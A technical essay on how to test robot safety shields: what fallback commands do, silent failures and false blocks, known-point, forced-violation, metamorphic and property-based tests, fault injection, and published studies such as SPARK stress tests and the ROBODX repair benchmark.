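A designer should plan for the shield itself to crash, since 27 of the 86 bugs whose effects Chen and colleagues could determine crashed the software. A timeout in the motor controller limits the damage. If the controller brakes when no command has arrived for 100 ms, a hand moving at 0.20 m/s travels at most another 2 cm plus the braking distance.

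An optimiser can also run correctly and find no solution. Suppose the hand is 2 cm from the plane, and that distance limits its forward speed to 0.04 m/s. An object 2 cm behind the hand approaches at 0.10 m/s, and the same kind of rule lets that gap close at no more than 0.04 m/s. The hand must therefore move forward at 0.06 m/s or faster, which exceeds its 0.04 m/s limit.

A solver normally reports this with a status code, but it may also return the numbers from its last attempt. Code that ignores the status sends those numbers to the motors, while code that reverts to the policy's action sends an unchecked command. Some designers add a *slack variable*, which lets the solver break a constraint at a penalty. The solver then nearly always returns a command, but that command may break the constraint, and no error appears unless the software monitors the slack. Standing still does not work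 in this example either, because the object arrives after 0.2 s.

### What the fallback tells the motors to do

When a shield rejects an action, the easiest substitute to program is a row of zeros. Its effect depends on how the motor controller interprets the numbers.

| Type of command | Effect of sending zero |
|---|---|
| Velocity | Brake to a standstill |
| Displacement | Stay at the current position |
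| Absolute hand position | Move to the origin of the coordinate frame |
| Absolute joint angles | Move to the pose in which every joint reads zero |
| Torque | Apply no torque, so the arm may sag unless the controller compensates for gravity |
| Normalised action | Often the middle of the range in the training data |

Under absolute position control, a zero command would move the hand in the running example half a metre back to the robot's base. This takes the hand away from the plane, so h rises and the log looks good even if the arm hits something on the way. With normalised actions, zero can push the hand forward. If displacements in the training data range from −10 to 30 mm per step, a normalised zero may mean 10 mm per step (0.2 m/s). On a gripper scale from 0 to 1, zero is one end of the range and may make the gripper drop the object.

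The zero actions in Qin and colleagues' work probably held the arms in place, because robosuite's pose controller normally interprets actions as displacements. However, documentation can be wrong about how a controller interprets commands. Chen and colleagues found a steering controller whose documentation specified position commands but whose code implemented velocity commands.

The hand does not stop at once, even when the shield correctly commands zero velocity. At 0.50 m/s with braking at 2 m/s², it travels another 6.25 cm. If the shield sends the zero command only when h has fallen to 5 cm, the hand stops 1.25 cm beyond the plane.

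A *verified stopping trajectory* accounts for this distance in advance. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) uses a shield that appends a complete stopping manoeuvre to a single step of the proposed motion. The shield computes all the space that the robot and the obstacles could occupy during the step and the stop, allowing for delays and measurement errors. If these spaces never overlap, the robot executes the step. Otherwise it executes the stopping manoeuvre that the shield verified one step earlier.

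A hand already moving at 0.50 m/s and 10 cm from the plane would travel 2.5 cm in the next step and 6.25 cm while stopping. The total is 8.75 cm, so the shield permits the step. The hand is then 7.5 cm from the plane, and another step followed by a stop would again take 8.75 cm. The shield rejects that step and carries out the stop it has already checked, which brings the hand to rest 1.25 cm before the plane. Because the stop is checked before the robot needs it, the hand can still stop in time if the solver finds no answer at the second step.

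Thumm and colleagues also use a zero vector as a neutral action when they can't find a better substitute for the policy's proposal. The shield still checks the resulting motion. In their task with a robot arm and a person, the action is a change in the robot's hand position, so a zero vector means the hand stays where it is.

### Silent failures and false blocks

An action is safe if the robot can take it for one step without breaking a rule and can still avoid breaking one afterward by using its fallback. Safety depends on the robot's true state, even if the shield has received a wrong position. A *false block* occurs when the shield intervenes against a safe action. A *silent failure* is a fault that lets the robot carry out an unsafe action while no component reports an error. The failure begins when the fault occurs, even if the policy doesn't propose an unsafe action until weeks later.

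By this definition, a shield with no faults can still cause false blocks. In the braking example, the robot could safely move at 0.50 m/s for one more step, but the running example's speed cap would have cut its speed to 0.20 m/s. An engineer can distinguish such built-in caution from a fault by recomputing the decision with the true inputs and the intended limits. If the shield no longer intervenes, a fault caused the original intervention.

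*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) defines a silent failure as an individual decision in which the runtime check authorises an action that the true state does not permit, or authorises any action on insufficient evidence. The second condition is useful for missing data, because it counts an approval based on a placeholder position as a failure even if the action turns out to be harmless. However, the definition covers only authorised actions. It does not count the shield that works from a frozen position and lets the hand through the plane, because that shield modifies each action rather than authorising it.

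A count of violations doesn't properly measure either kind of error. A shield that replaces every action with a stop prevents all violations that the robot's own motion would cause, so it gets a perfect score even though it blocks every safe action. The share of episodes that the robot completes without a violation is a better measure, because a stopped robot scores zero. This measure requires a policy that can complete the task without the shield, which Qin and colleagues mostly lacked. Testers can avoid that requirement by replaying a known useful motion through the shield.

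### Is stopping safe?

One defence of blanket blocking is that a stationary robot hurts nobody, so false blocks only waste time. This is largely right for many robots. Thumm and colleagues, citing the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-1, give a completely stopped robot as an example of a state that remains safe. If the hand's position is missing, a controlled stop is also much better than assuming the hand is at the origin.

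The reply fails where the surroundings can make a stationary robot unsafe. In one task that Thumm and colleagues simulated, buttons can change from permitted to forbidden while the robot is touching them. A robot that has stopped on such a button breaks the rule without moving, so the researchers had to leave the buttons out of the shield's guarantee. A hand that stays still in front of an approaching object has the same problem.

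Blanket blocking did not make Qin and colleagues' two-armed robot safe. Their shield zeroed 75% of the actions, yet 3,973 violations remained. It monitored only the first arm's position, so it did not detect commands that drove the second arm out of bounds.

Stopping the robot also cannot be the standard for evaluating a shield, because switching off the motors would meet it without any software. A shield is useful only if it permits safe work. Operators have a reason to disable a shield that blocks all work, although none of these studies measured how often that happens.

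### When the policy and the shield keep disagreeing

A shield can also block progress when it has none of these faults. It corrects an action but does not change the policy, which proposes much the same action at the next step. *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this *policy-shield mismatch*. In the running example, if the object to be grasped is beyond the plane, the hand slows down in front of the plane and stays there until time runs out, even though every intervention is correct.

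Cui and colleagues ran AEGIS, the ellipsoid-based shield, on ten simulated tasks with stationary obstacles. With π0.5 as the policy, the shield reduced the average penalty for contact caused by the policy from 47.76 to 29.01, but also reduced task success from 66.0% to 49.1%. With the older π0, the penalty fell from 10.62 to 6.27 and task success from 47.5% to 44.9%.

The largest drop in success, from 81.3% to 1.3%, occurred when π0.5 had to pick up an onion near some bottles. In one episode, AEGIS intervened continuously from step 40 to step 88, pushing the gripper away from the bottles and therefore also from the onion, and the robot eventually ran out of time. Without the shield, the policy had caused almost no contact on this task, with an average cost of 0.067, so the shield could prevent very little.

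By contrast, the benchmark's official cost fell from 16.33 to 0.27 on the same task. Cui and colleagues subtract from this cost a part that they attribute to the initial state. In their results for the harder tasks, this part is about 0.2 for each percentage point of success, so the official cost falls when the robot succeeds less often. A shield can therefore lower this cost, too, by preventing the task.

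Disagreement may not explain the whole loss. AEGIS estimated the obstacles from camera images, and ellipsoids that were too large or misplaced would also have kept the gripper away from the onion. The shield's effect also varied between tasks. On an easier tomato task, the shield raised π0.5's success from 85% to 94%. In a paired comparison of 46 episodes on a mango task, it turned eight successes into failures and five failures into successes, a difference that could be due to chance.

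To reduce the disagreement, Cui and colleagues recorded what the shield would have done without letting it intervene, and trained the policy on the useful corrections. Without a shield, the retrained π0.5 reached 74.5% success with a contact cost of 30.76, close to that of AEGIS. But it has no runtime guarantee, and they tested it only in simulation with stationary obstacles.

Thumm and colleagues keep the shield but adjust the policy's actions before they trigger an emergency stop. On a simulated reaching task near a person, this reduced emergency interventions from 2.5% of the policy's steps to about 0.25%, with little or no loss of performance. Simply penalising interventions during training worked poorly in one of their navigation tasks. A penalty of 0.01 did not change how often the shield intervened, while with a penalty of 0.1 the policy learned to avoid the shield above all else and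 its performance dropped sharply.

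## Tests with a known right answer

An ordinary test suite would miss many of the faults described so far, because the tests often repeat the mistake in the code. Suppose a developer believes that the robot reports positions in millimetres, when it actually reports them in metres. The developer sets the limit to 600 and writes a test that gives the shield a position of 500 and expects h = 100. The test passes, but on the robot the shield never intervenes.

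Software engineers call the source of a test's right answer its *oracle*. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of software testing in robotics, describes oracles as particularly hard to obtain for robots, because physical interaction and varying hardware add to the usual problem of incomplete specifications. For a shield, the right answer is often easy to calculate, but hard to derive independently of the assumptions in the code.

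Besides a tape measure, an engineer can use a second implementation as an independent source. In *differential testing*, the engineer runs two programs on the same input and looks for disagreements. This works only to the extent that the programs are independent. They will agree on a wrong answer if both read the camera's position from the same incorrect configuration file, or if one person wrote both after confusing parent and child frames. A *metamorphic test* changes the input in a known way, such as shifting the whole scene, and checks that the output changes in the matching way, so the engineer doesn't need the right answer for any single input. *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) names differential and metamorphic testing as the most influential "partial" oracles, which can judge some outputs automatically but not all.

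### Known points and known motions

To check a camera's transform, an engineer marks a point on the bench and measures its position from the robot's base, say (0.60, 0.20, 0.05) m. The shield's software locates the mark through the camera. The arm then touches the mark with the tip of its tool and reports the tip's position. All three positions should agree within the part of the margin set aside for sensing errors. Because the coordinates are distinct and nonzero, common mistakes are easy to detect. Swapping y and z moves the result by 0.21 m, and reversing the left-right axis moves it by 0.40 m. A mark straight ahead of the base, at (0.60, 0, 0), would reveal neither mistake.

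Three marks that do not lie on one line determine both the error in angle and the error in displacement. With only one mark, the two errors can cancel at that point. The marks should be far apart, since the effect of a wrong angle grows with distance.

The tape measure is still needed when the arm and the camera agree, because both can have the same error. This happens if somebody calibrated the camera by touching points with the arm while the software had the wrong tool length.

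Measuring the hand's movement with a ruler can also check the scale of an action. With the hand far from any obstacle, a script sends 0.01 along one axis at each of 20 steps, which together take one second. The hand moves 10 mm if the motor controller treats 0.01 as a speed in metres per second, or 200 mm if it treats 0.01 as a displacement in metres.

### Converting there and back

A there-and-back check converts a point from the base frame to the camera frame and back, then compares the result with the original point. It needs no measurements, so it is easy to automate. It can expose a return conversion that does not undo the outward one. The inverse of R·p + t must first subtract t and then reverse the rotation. Code that reverses the rotation first gives the right result when there is no rotation, but with a quarter turn and t = (0.50, 0), it returns the point (0.10, 0) as (−0.40, −0.50).

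A there-and-back check misses an error that is present in both directions. For example, the earlier configuration file places the camera 0.80 m ahead of the base when it is really at 0.50 m. The software converts an obstacle position of 0.60 m to −0.20 m in the camera's frame, then adds 0.80 m back and gets 0.60 m. This happens with any wrong transform, because a correctly computed inverse undoes whatever the transform did. Two conversion functions that return their input unchanged would also pass. The check is therefore only useful together with at least one known point.

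### Forced violations

A *forced-violation test* commands a motion that is known to break the rule and checks, by independent measurement, that the robot does not make it. For the hand and the plane, the procedure could be:

1. Put the forbidden plane in empty space, so that the hand hits nothing if the test fails.
2. Run a script that pushes toward the plane at 0.50 m/s with the shield off, and confirm that the hand crosses. Otherwise a script that never reaches the plane would make any shield look good.
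3. Turn the shield on and repeat the motion.
4. Measure where the hand goes with a laser distance sensor, a motion-capture system or a thread stretched across the plane.
5. Repeat in both directions along every axis, and along at least one diagonal.

With a correct shield, the hand is at about 0.588 m after one second and never passes 0.60 m. The test should run at the policy's full speed, because small steps can hide an overshoot.

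The test has to measure the hand's actual motion, not the command in the shield's log. In the earlier example, where speeds were executed as displacements, the log showed a reasonable correction at the same step in which the hand crossed the plane.

Testing both directions matters because a speed limit can work going forward and fail in reverse. *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2018) reports such a fault in a robotic vehicle. The code compared the limit with the signed speed instead of the absolute speed, so a reverse speed of −3 m/s would count as below a limit of 2 m/s.

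### Motions that must get through

Forced-violation tests can't detect a shield that blocks useful motion, since even a robot with its motors off passes them all. A *pass-through test* replays a useful motion known to be safe and checks that the shield lets it through. The motion has to satisfy the shield's rule as well as be physically safe, because a working shield can slow a motion that is safe but fast. In the running example, an approach at 0.10 m/s from 0.40 m to 0.54 m qualifies, because the cap at 0.54 m is 0.12 m/s. A retreat at 0.50 m/s also qualifies. The shield's output should equal its input to within rounding, including the gripper command. This test would have exposed the misplaced forbidden zone in the system of Qin and colleagues.

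The recording should come from a complete task, such as picking up an object and putting it down. A few test motions in the middle of the workspace would not reveal a limit that blocks only the last centimetres before a grasp.

### Inputs that are wrong, missing or old

The shield should use the same state that the robot reports. To check this, an engineer logs both states with their timestamps while the hand is moving, because a frozen value looks correct when the hand is still. The engineer then compares them, allowing for the hand's motion between the two readings. This test detects a lookup that returns the origin or an old position, but it misses errors in the robot's own report, such as a wrong tool length, because they appear in both logged states.

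A missing-field test removes one input at a time during a motion. The tester tries omitting the field, replacing it with zero or NaN, and stopping the program that publishes it. In each case the shield should command its fallback and raise an alarm, and the tester should measure how far the hand travels before it stops. An empty obstacle list needs its own test, with a real object on the table.

NaN belongs on that list. Hutchison and colleagues found that when one robot's measured speed was NaN, the software never detected that the robot was above its speed limit, and the robot sped up indefinitely.

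Their results also suggest that such tests should start from a running robot. They replaced individual values in live messages on real robot systems and analysed more than 150 bugs from 11 projects. Of the 133 bugs they could classify by the messages required, 74 needed start-up messages to bring the system into a suitable state, further messages to carry the bad value through it, or both. A single bad value in a single field was enough to trigger 42% of the bugs, so testers usually don't need to begin with complicated combinations.

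Tests of old timestamps should use ages on either side of the limit. With the 56 ms limit calculated earlier for a 5 cm margin, the shield should accept a position that is 40 ms old and reject one that is 70 ms old. It should also reject a position stamped 100 ms in the future. Hutchison and colleagues seldom found meaningful bugs by altering timestamps and usually left them alone, but they were inserting exceptional values, which the communication software often rejected at once. A timestamp 70 ms in the past is ordinary and would reach the shield. The tester should also send an old position with a fresh timestamp. The age check will accept it, so this tests whether the shield also compares the measured position with the motion it has commanded.

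### Property-based testing

The tests above use examples that a person chose. In *property-based testing*, the developer writes a rule that should hold for every input, and a library generates many inputs to find one that breaks it. In *Property-Based Testing for the Robot Operating System*, Santos, Cunha and Macedo (2018) give the standard example: reversing a list twice returns the original list. (A function that leaves the list unchanged also passes, which is the weakness of the there-and-back check.) For robots, they propose rules such as "a stop command must follow within one second after a bump sensor reports contact". Their prototype reads the structure of a ROS system from its source code and generates test scripts that send it random messages. Because the inputs are random, they recommend the method mainly for pure software and simulated hardware.

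A shield in the running example should have two properties for every hand position, plane and proposed velocity:

- Starting from a safe position, the true distance to the plane after one step is at least 0.9 times the distance before it.
- If the proposal already respects the speed cap, the shield returns it unchanged.

A shield that always stops the robot satisfies only the distance property, while one that passes every command satisfies only the other property. The test has to compute the true distance from its own copy of the scene. If it uses the shield's h, a coordinate-frame error will corrupt both the shield and the test.

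Random inputs rarely land near the boundary, where many bugs are. *Schema-guided Testing of Message-oriented Systems* (2022), by the same researchers, uses the rule to choose inputs. In its example, a laser reading below 40 cm must cause a zero-velocity command within 500 ms, so the generator puts such a reading in each message sequence and surrounds it with random readings. The developer can also exclude readings that a real sensor would not produce, such as negative distances.

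That saves time, but for a shield it can exclude exactly the inputs that a sign or unit fault would produce. The rule also depends on the sensor's unit. If the sensor reported metres, nearly every reading would be below 40, and the rule would require the robot to stand still. A property may therefore contain the same errors as the shield if the same person wrote both.

The technique has found real faults. Santos and colleagues report that, on two ROS systems, the automatically derived sequences were effective at exposing bugs caused by message order. *PGFuzz* (2021) measures how close a drone is to violating a written policy and searches for inputs that bring it closer. Using 56 policies, it found 156 previously unknown bugs in the autopilots ArduPilot, PX4 and Paparazzi, and the developers acknowledged 106 of them. Written rules matter because a test that checks only for crashes would miss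 many failures. In one system with a safety specification, Hutchison and colleagues found that 64% of the bugs violated the specification without causing a crash or a hang.

### Shifting, rotating and rescaling the scene

Metamorphic tests check how a shield's output changes when its input changes, so they don't require knowing the correct velocity. They suit a shield because physics does not depend on the choice of coordinate frame. If the hand, the obstacle and the proposed velocity all rotate by 90 degrees, the shield's output should also rotate by 90 degrees. If the hand and obstacle both shift by 0.30 m in the same direction, the output velocity should not change.

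*MarMot* (2023) applies such relations to self-driving systems but notes that satisfying one does not guarantee correct behaviour. The running example shows how a rotation test can miss a serious fault.

Let n be the plane's normal, b its distance from the origin and p the hand's position, all in two dimensions. The correct safety value is h = b − n·p. With n = (1, 0), b = 0.60 and p = (0.50, 0), this gives 0.10. Suppose a frame error turns the normal by a constant angle, so that the shield uses E·n instead of n, while b remains correct. The shield then computes:

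h = b − (E·n)·p

For a 30-degree error, E·n is (0.866, 0.5) and h is 0.60 − 0.433 = 0.167. If the policy commands 0.50 m/s straight ahead, the shield lets the hand approach at 0.41 m/s, about twice the permitted speed.

Now rotate the whole scene about the origin by some rotation R. The true normal becomes R·n and the hand's position R·p, while b stays the same. The shield computes:

b − (E·R·n)·(R·p) = b − (R·E·n)·(R·p) = b − (E·n)·p

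The first equality holds because rotations in a plane *commute*, meaning their order does not matter. The second holds because rotating two vectors together leaves their dot product unchanged, so h is still 0.167. The shield also corrects the velocity along R·E·n, which is its old correction direction rotated with the scene. The output therefore rotates as the relation requires, and the test passes for every angle.

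A shift gives a different result. If the scene moves by d, the plane's distance becomes b + n·d and the hand's position p + d. The shield computes:

b + n·d − (E·n)·(p + d) = [b − (E·n)·p] + (n − E·n)·d

The part in brackets is the old h. A correct shield has E·n = n, so the extra term disappears. With the 30-degree error, moving the scene 0.30 m to the left changes h from 0.167 to 0.017, and the test fails, as it should. The direction of the shift matters when the error is small. With a 5-degree error, a 0.30 m shift along the plane changes h by 26 mm, but a shift of the same length toward the plane changes it by only 1.1 mm. In principle, any two shifts that are not parallel are enough to reveal an error, because n − E·n cannot be perpendicular to both unless it is zero.

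This result depends on how the shield stores the plane. If it stores a point q on the plane and computes (E·n)·(q − p), the shift cancels, and the faulty shield passes both tests. A forced-violation test still detects the fault, because the hand slides along the tilted plane and crosses the real plane.

In three dimensions, rotations about different axes generally do not commute, so turning the scene about a second axis can reveal the error. Rotating about a point away from the origin also helps, because it is equivalent to rotating about the origin and then shifting. If a camera's angle is wrong, the rotation that hides the error is about the camera's position, so placing the camera above the centre of a turntable is a poor way to find an error about the vertical axis.

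The tester can also restate every length in millimetres, which should leave the physical motion unchanged. The position becomes 500, the limit 600 and the proposal 500 mm/s, and the shield should return 200 mm/s. This reveals constants hidden in the code. If a programmer wrote a margin of 0.05 m as the bare number 0.05, the cap is 0.10 m/s with inputs in metres but 199.9 mm/s, instead of 100 mm/s, with inputs in millimetres. Restating times as well tests the factor 2, which has to become 0.002 per millisecond. The test misses a limit that is always a thousand times too large, because multiplying every length by a thousand keeps the error in proportion. Plane rotations have a similar blind spot because they also commute.

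| Constant fault | Shift the scene | Rotate it about the origin | Restate all lengths in millimetres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position wrong by 0.30 m | Missed | Revealed | Missed |
| Normal turned by 30°, plane stored by its distance | Revealed | Missed | Missed |
| Limit a thousand times too large | Revealed in h | Missed | Missed |
| Margin written as a bare 0.05 | Missed | Missed | Revealed |

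The table applies when the camera stays in place and the scene moves. With the oversized limit, the tester has to compare h as well as the output. A shift of 0.10 m toward the plane changes h from 599.5 to 699.4, but the shield passes the policy's 0.50 m/s both before and after the shift.

### Published metamorphic tests

Adigun, Eisele and Felderer (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations*, warn that a relation is less useful when the implementation cancels out the change between the two tests. The commuting rotations are an example. They flew a simulated drone around obstacles to a point 100 m away and back. They first planned to require the same number of avoidance manoeuvres in both directions, but a correct algorithm might choose different paths, so they required at least one manoeuvre each way instead.

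Over 15 runs, the most common manoeuvre counts were about 12 on the way out and 6 on the way back. In one logged run, the drone covered 190 m in 252 seconds going out and 127 m in 76 seconds coming back, and the relation still passed. Twice, the drone touched a parked fire truck, because its laser scanner measures only in a horizontal plane. The relation counts manoeuvres, so it could not detect either contact.

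The flights exposed a bug. While avoiding an obstacle, the drone sometimes registered waypoints as reached when it was far from them, and then landed. One of the software's developers suggested suspending waypoint pursuit during avoidance. With that change, the researchers could no longer reproduce the problem.

Another relation required two drones to take the same time in both directions, to within 3 seconds. It failed once, when a drone responded about 7 seconds late. Adigun and colleagues attributed the delay to an overloaded system and widened the tolerance to 10 seconds. The wider tolerance may be reasonable for comparing flight paths, but in a shield the overload could be the fault the test was meant to find.

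*Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026) is probably the largest such study of VLA policies. The researchers took 1,864 simulated runs in which one of five policies had completed its task and altered each run in five ways, giving 9,320 follow-up tests. Replacing the verb in the instruction with a synonym, changing the lighting or adding an object 0.1 m from the target should leave the hand's path about the same. Negating the instruction should change the path, and moving the target should change it roughly in proportion to how far the target moved.

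The researchers compared paths by the Fréchet distance, roughly the largest gap between two paths when a point moves along each from start to end. They also ran the usual check of whether the robot had finished its task. Each row of the table gives the number of follow-up tests that failed one or both checks.

| Distance threshold | Task check only | Relation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 640 | 3,527 | 3,655 |
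| 0.2 m | 1,776 | 1,991 | 2,519 |
| 0.3 m | 2,877 | 882 | 1,418 |

The relations exposed collisions, unsteady motion and needless detours that the task check had accepted. Adding an irrelevant object caused the most violations in most settings. But Valle and colleagues set the thresholds at about the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis, so the totals depend heavily on that choice. About 77% of follow-up tests violated a relation at the strictest threshold and about 25% at the loosest. The researchers describe a violation as only a potential fault.

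They tested the policy, whose path can vary from run to run for harmless reasons. A shield is easier to test this way. Given the same recorded state and proposal, it should return the same command, so a tester can run it without the policy and set a tolerance little larger than the solver's numerical error. If the test has to run the whole robot, the tolerance must be larger. For example, *ROBODX* (Dan, 2026) runs simulated navigation missions in an original world and a shifted and rotated copy, and requires the paths to match within 0.02 m.

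### From unit tests to the real robot

A unit test runs one function, such as the conversion from camera to base coordinates. It takes milliseconds, so it is well suited to metamorphic tests and to trying thousands of generated inputs, but it cannot show that the function receives the right data. *RoboBugBench* (2026), a collection of 33 real defects in ROS 2 software, suggests that making a robot behave correctly is much harder than keeping its processes running. Its graders compile each proposed repair and run the robot. Frontier AI models repaired 66.7% of the defects when graded on whether a process stayed alive, but only 22.2% when graded on how the robot behaved.

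Simulation tests the connected software without risk to people or equipment. However, a simulator that shares the shield's transform code can hide faults in that code. To produce a camera measurement, the simulator converts an obstacle's true position p into the camera's frame, giving T⁻¹·p. The shield converts it back, giving T·T⁻¹·p = p, which is correct even if T has the camera in the wrong place or the quaternion in the wrong order. To reveal such faults, the simulator needs its own conversion code and a separately measured camera position.

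Tests can also miss timing problems. Patelli and Mottola point out in *Model-based Real-time Testing of Drone Autopilots* that developers verify autopilots mainly in simulation, which may overlook when the control loop runs. A simulator can pause the world while the shield calculates, but on a real robot, a hand moving at 0.50 m/s travels 4 cm during an 80 ms calculation.

A *hardware-in-the-loop* test closes part of this gap by running the shield on the robot's own computer, at its real speed, while a simulator supplies the sensor data and receives the motor commands. It can reveal missed deadlines, clock differences and slow messages. It suits tests with old timestamps or missing fields, because the tester can delay or cut any message without moving a real arm. But the camera's mounting, the tool's length and the motors' response are still simulated.

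Some things can be wrong only on the physical robot, so the final known-point and forced-violation tests have to run there. *Breaking Bots* (Timperley, 2023), a talk on testing more than 30 robot systems, includes a case in which a spurious speed command made a physical robot exceed its speed limit. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* finds that system-level tests late in development dominate the research on robot testing, and recommends moving testing earlier. For a shield, the late tests can then be limited to a handful of marked points and a forced violation in each direction, which take far less time on the robot than thousands of generated cases would.

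## Fault injection and mutation testing

In *fault injection*, engineers corrupt the inputs of a shield they think is correct and measure what the robot does. In *mutation testing*, they create a *mutant*, a copy of the software with one deliberate fault, and run the tests on it. The tests *kill* the mutant if at least one of them fails. Otherwise, the mutant *survives*. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

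The same change can be used for both fault injection and mutation testing. Suppose an engineer delays the hand's position by 200 ms in the running example. Fault injection measures how far the hand then goes past the plane, which is about 1.3 mm, while mutation testing checks whether the tests report the delay.

### Noise, delay and crowding

In *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026) injected faults into the inputs of six shields. SPARK is a benchmark for filters that keep humanoid robots from colliding with things. In the tests, a simulated Unitree G1 robot reached for goals among stationary obstacles. CBF is a barrier-function filter, PFM pushes the robot away from obstacles with repulsive terms, and SMA reacts when the robot gets close to a constraint's boundary. SSA, RSSA and RSSS belong to a family that keeps the robot's state inside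 a computed safe set.

The researchers replaced the function that computes the distances between the robot's parts and the obstacles, which made the filter's data wrong without changing the simulated world. In one test they added random noise to each distance, with a standard deviation between 0.02 and 0.10. In another they returned distances that were up to 10 simulation steps old. Each run lasted 2,000 steps, and they counted the steps in which any part of the robot overlapped an obstacle.

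Noise and delay affected the filters differently. Under low and medium noise, PFM had far more collision steps and larger goal errors, while CBF stayed fairly stable. Under delay, the filters' results were closer together, and PFM had the fewest collision steps. SSA, which had performed well under noise, had the most collision steps at the longest delay. A team that looks only at noise results could therefore choose the wrong filter for a robot with slow sensors.

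The third test left the data intact and changed the number of obstacles. The results cover five filters, with one listed as SSS instead of RSSS. The last three columns give the final distance between the arm and its goal.

| Filter | Collision steps, 5 obstacles | 15 | 30 | Goal distance, 5 obstacles | 15 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBF | 0 | 35 | 106 | 0.046 | 0.060 | 0.091 |
| PFM | 0 | 258 | 646 | 0.062 | 0.079 | 0.143 |
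| SMA | 0 | 168 | 96 | 0.048 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| SSS | 0 | 164 | 136 | 0.047 | 0.058 | 0.093 |
| SSA | 166 | 314 | 294 | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.074 |

With 5 obstacles, four filters had no collisions, so this setting could not distinguish them. Three filters had fewer collision steps with 30 obstacles than with 15. More obstacles should not make a robot safer, so obstacle positions or chance differences between runs probably account for part of these numbers.

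The study covers only one SPARK benchmark case, and its baseline comparison used only three random seeds because a full run often took several hours per seed. Ghosh and colleagues call the noise and delay results preliminary, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. Some runs repeatedly printed "No Solution", which suggests the filter's constraints had become impossible to satisfy, but the researchers did not measure how often this happened.

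Random noise is also a milder test than most faults in the earlier sections. Suppose the policy in the running example always pushes toward the plane, and each reading of h has a new random error ε with standard deviation σ. The hand advances by a tenth of the reading, so the next distance is 0.9·h − 0.1·ε. If V is the variance of h once it has settled, then:

V = 0.81·V + 0.01·σ²

This gives the hand's position a standard deviation of about 0.23·σ around the plane, or 4.6 mm when σ = 0.02 m. A constant error of 0.02 m in the unsafe direction, such as one from a badly calibrated camera, moves the hand 20 mm past the plane and keeps it there. A filter that tolerates noise of 0.10 may fail with a much smaller constant error, because noise averages out over successive steps while a wrong unit or transform has the same effect at each step.

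### Checking that the fault took effect

An injected fault is informative only if it reaches the software under test. If someone patches a function that the robot never calls, every shield passes the test. *EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for testing robot policies in simulation that checks whether each fault took effect. Its eight kinds of fault include hiding an object in the image, changing an object's friction and delaying the commands to one arm. For each run, the framework records evidence that the fault occurred, such as the altered image or the times of the delayed commands.

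The researchers planned tests for 74 combinations of task, policy and fault, but obtained valid evidence for only 63. In 82 valid runs, the policy completed its task but broke a safety rule, which a test that recorded only task success would have missed. EAST tests policies, not shields, but its evidence check would work equally well for a shield. For a delayed-position fault, the tester would log the age of each position value at the point where the shield reads it.

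Tian and colleagues count delays in calls to the policy, and Ghosh and colleagues in simulation steps. To convert either into a distance, the tester needs to know how long a call or step lasts. A hand moving at 0.50 m/s travels 1 cm during ten 2 ms steps but 25 cm during ten 50 ms steps.

Fault injection can also test a robot's alarms. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks whether a learned barrier function still fits the robot's behaviour. The function, B, is high near danger, the reverse of h, and should not rise on average. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it at each step by 1 + λδ, where δ is the latest change in B and λ is a weight based on earlier changes. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 1/α. With α = 0.05, the threshold is 20, and the chance of a false alarm in an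 episode is at most 5% as long as the barrier condition holds.

That guarantee limits false alarms but not missed detections. If the reported position freezes, B stops changing, δ is zero, and the score stays the same while the hand keeps moving. Injecting a frozen position would show that this monitor cannot replace a check on the age of the data. In a closed-loop test with a VLA policy, Cao and colleagues found that the monitor and a predefined intervention reduced the number of unsafe runs and added 0.43 ms per step.

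### A missing speed cap

ROBODX, Dan's navigation benchmark, shows how a missing safety function can escape good tests. A program injects faults into working software for a simulated two-wheeled robot, and AI coding agents try to repair the software. Of the 143 kinds of fault, 45 are in coordinate transforms, 37 in timing, 26 in message routes, and 35 in control laws and configuration values. In one, a safety timeout compares microseconds with a threshold that is wrong by a factor of a thousand. In another, the controller puts the turn rate in a message field that the motors do not read.

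A hidden checker accepts a repair only if the software passes its unit tests, the robot correctly drives 21 missions that the agents never see, and the robot's path stays the same in a shifted and rotated world. The driving tests matter because the unrepaired software passes the unit tests on 35 of the 94 tasks that Dan analysed.

One task has two faults. The first reduces the heading gain, which determines how hard the robot steers back toward its route, from 2.0 to 0.2. The second removes a cap on the speed command, so the robot no longer slows down while it turns toward a distant waypoint. The robot fails six of the 21 missions when only the gain is reduced. It fails none when only the cap is removed, because it still turns quickly enough with the correct gain. With both faults, it turns slowly at full forward speed, swings wide and fails 16.

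Claude Opus 5.5 restored the gain but left the cap out, and the checker accepted the repair. Across 50 tasks with two faults, the checker accepted 49 of Opus's repairs, but only 17 of them had removed both faults. GPT 6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 removed both in about half of their accepted repairs.

Missing documentation partly explains the result of 17 out of 49. Of the 32 faults Opus left, 18 were configuration constants whose correct values the documentation did not state. On tasks where the documentation made clear how to correct every fault that was harmless by itself, Opus removed both faults in 14 of 19 accepted repairs. Missing documentation does not explain why the speed cap was not added, because the documentation gives the robot's rated speed. The cap was still missing in all 38 accepted repairs of tasks that included this fault, across ten runs with five models.

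Measuring the robot's speed directly can also fail to reveal a missing cap. In a separate part of the study, Opus had to identify the faults from measurements without seeing the code. It sent the robot down a long straight, measured a peak speed of 0.6 m/s, the rated limit, and ruled out a missing cap. But a later line of code also limits the speed, so the peak is 0.6 m/s with or without the cap. Testing one safety layer may therefore require switching off the others or measuring something that only that layer affects.

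Dan's results come from generated faults in simulated wheeled robots, not from tests of shields. The problem still applies to shields, because a shield affects the robot only when something else goes wrong. If a policy behaves well in a thousand test runs, deleting the shield changes none of them. A forced-violation test commands the unsafe motion directly, which supplies the second fault needed to reveal a broken shield.

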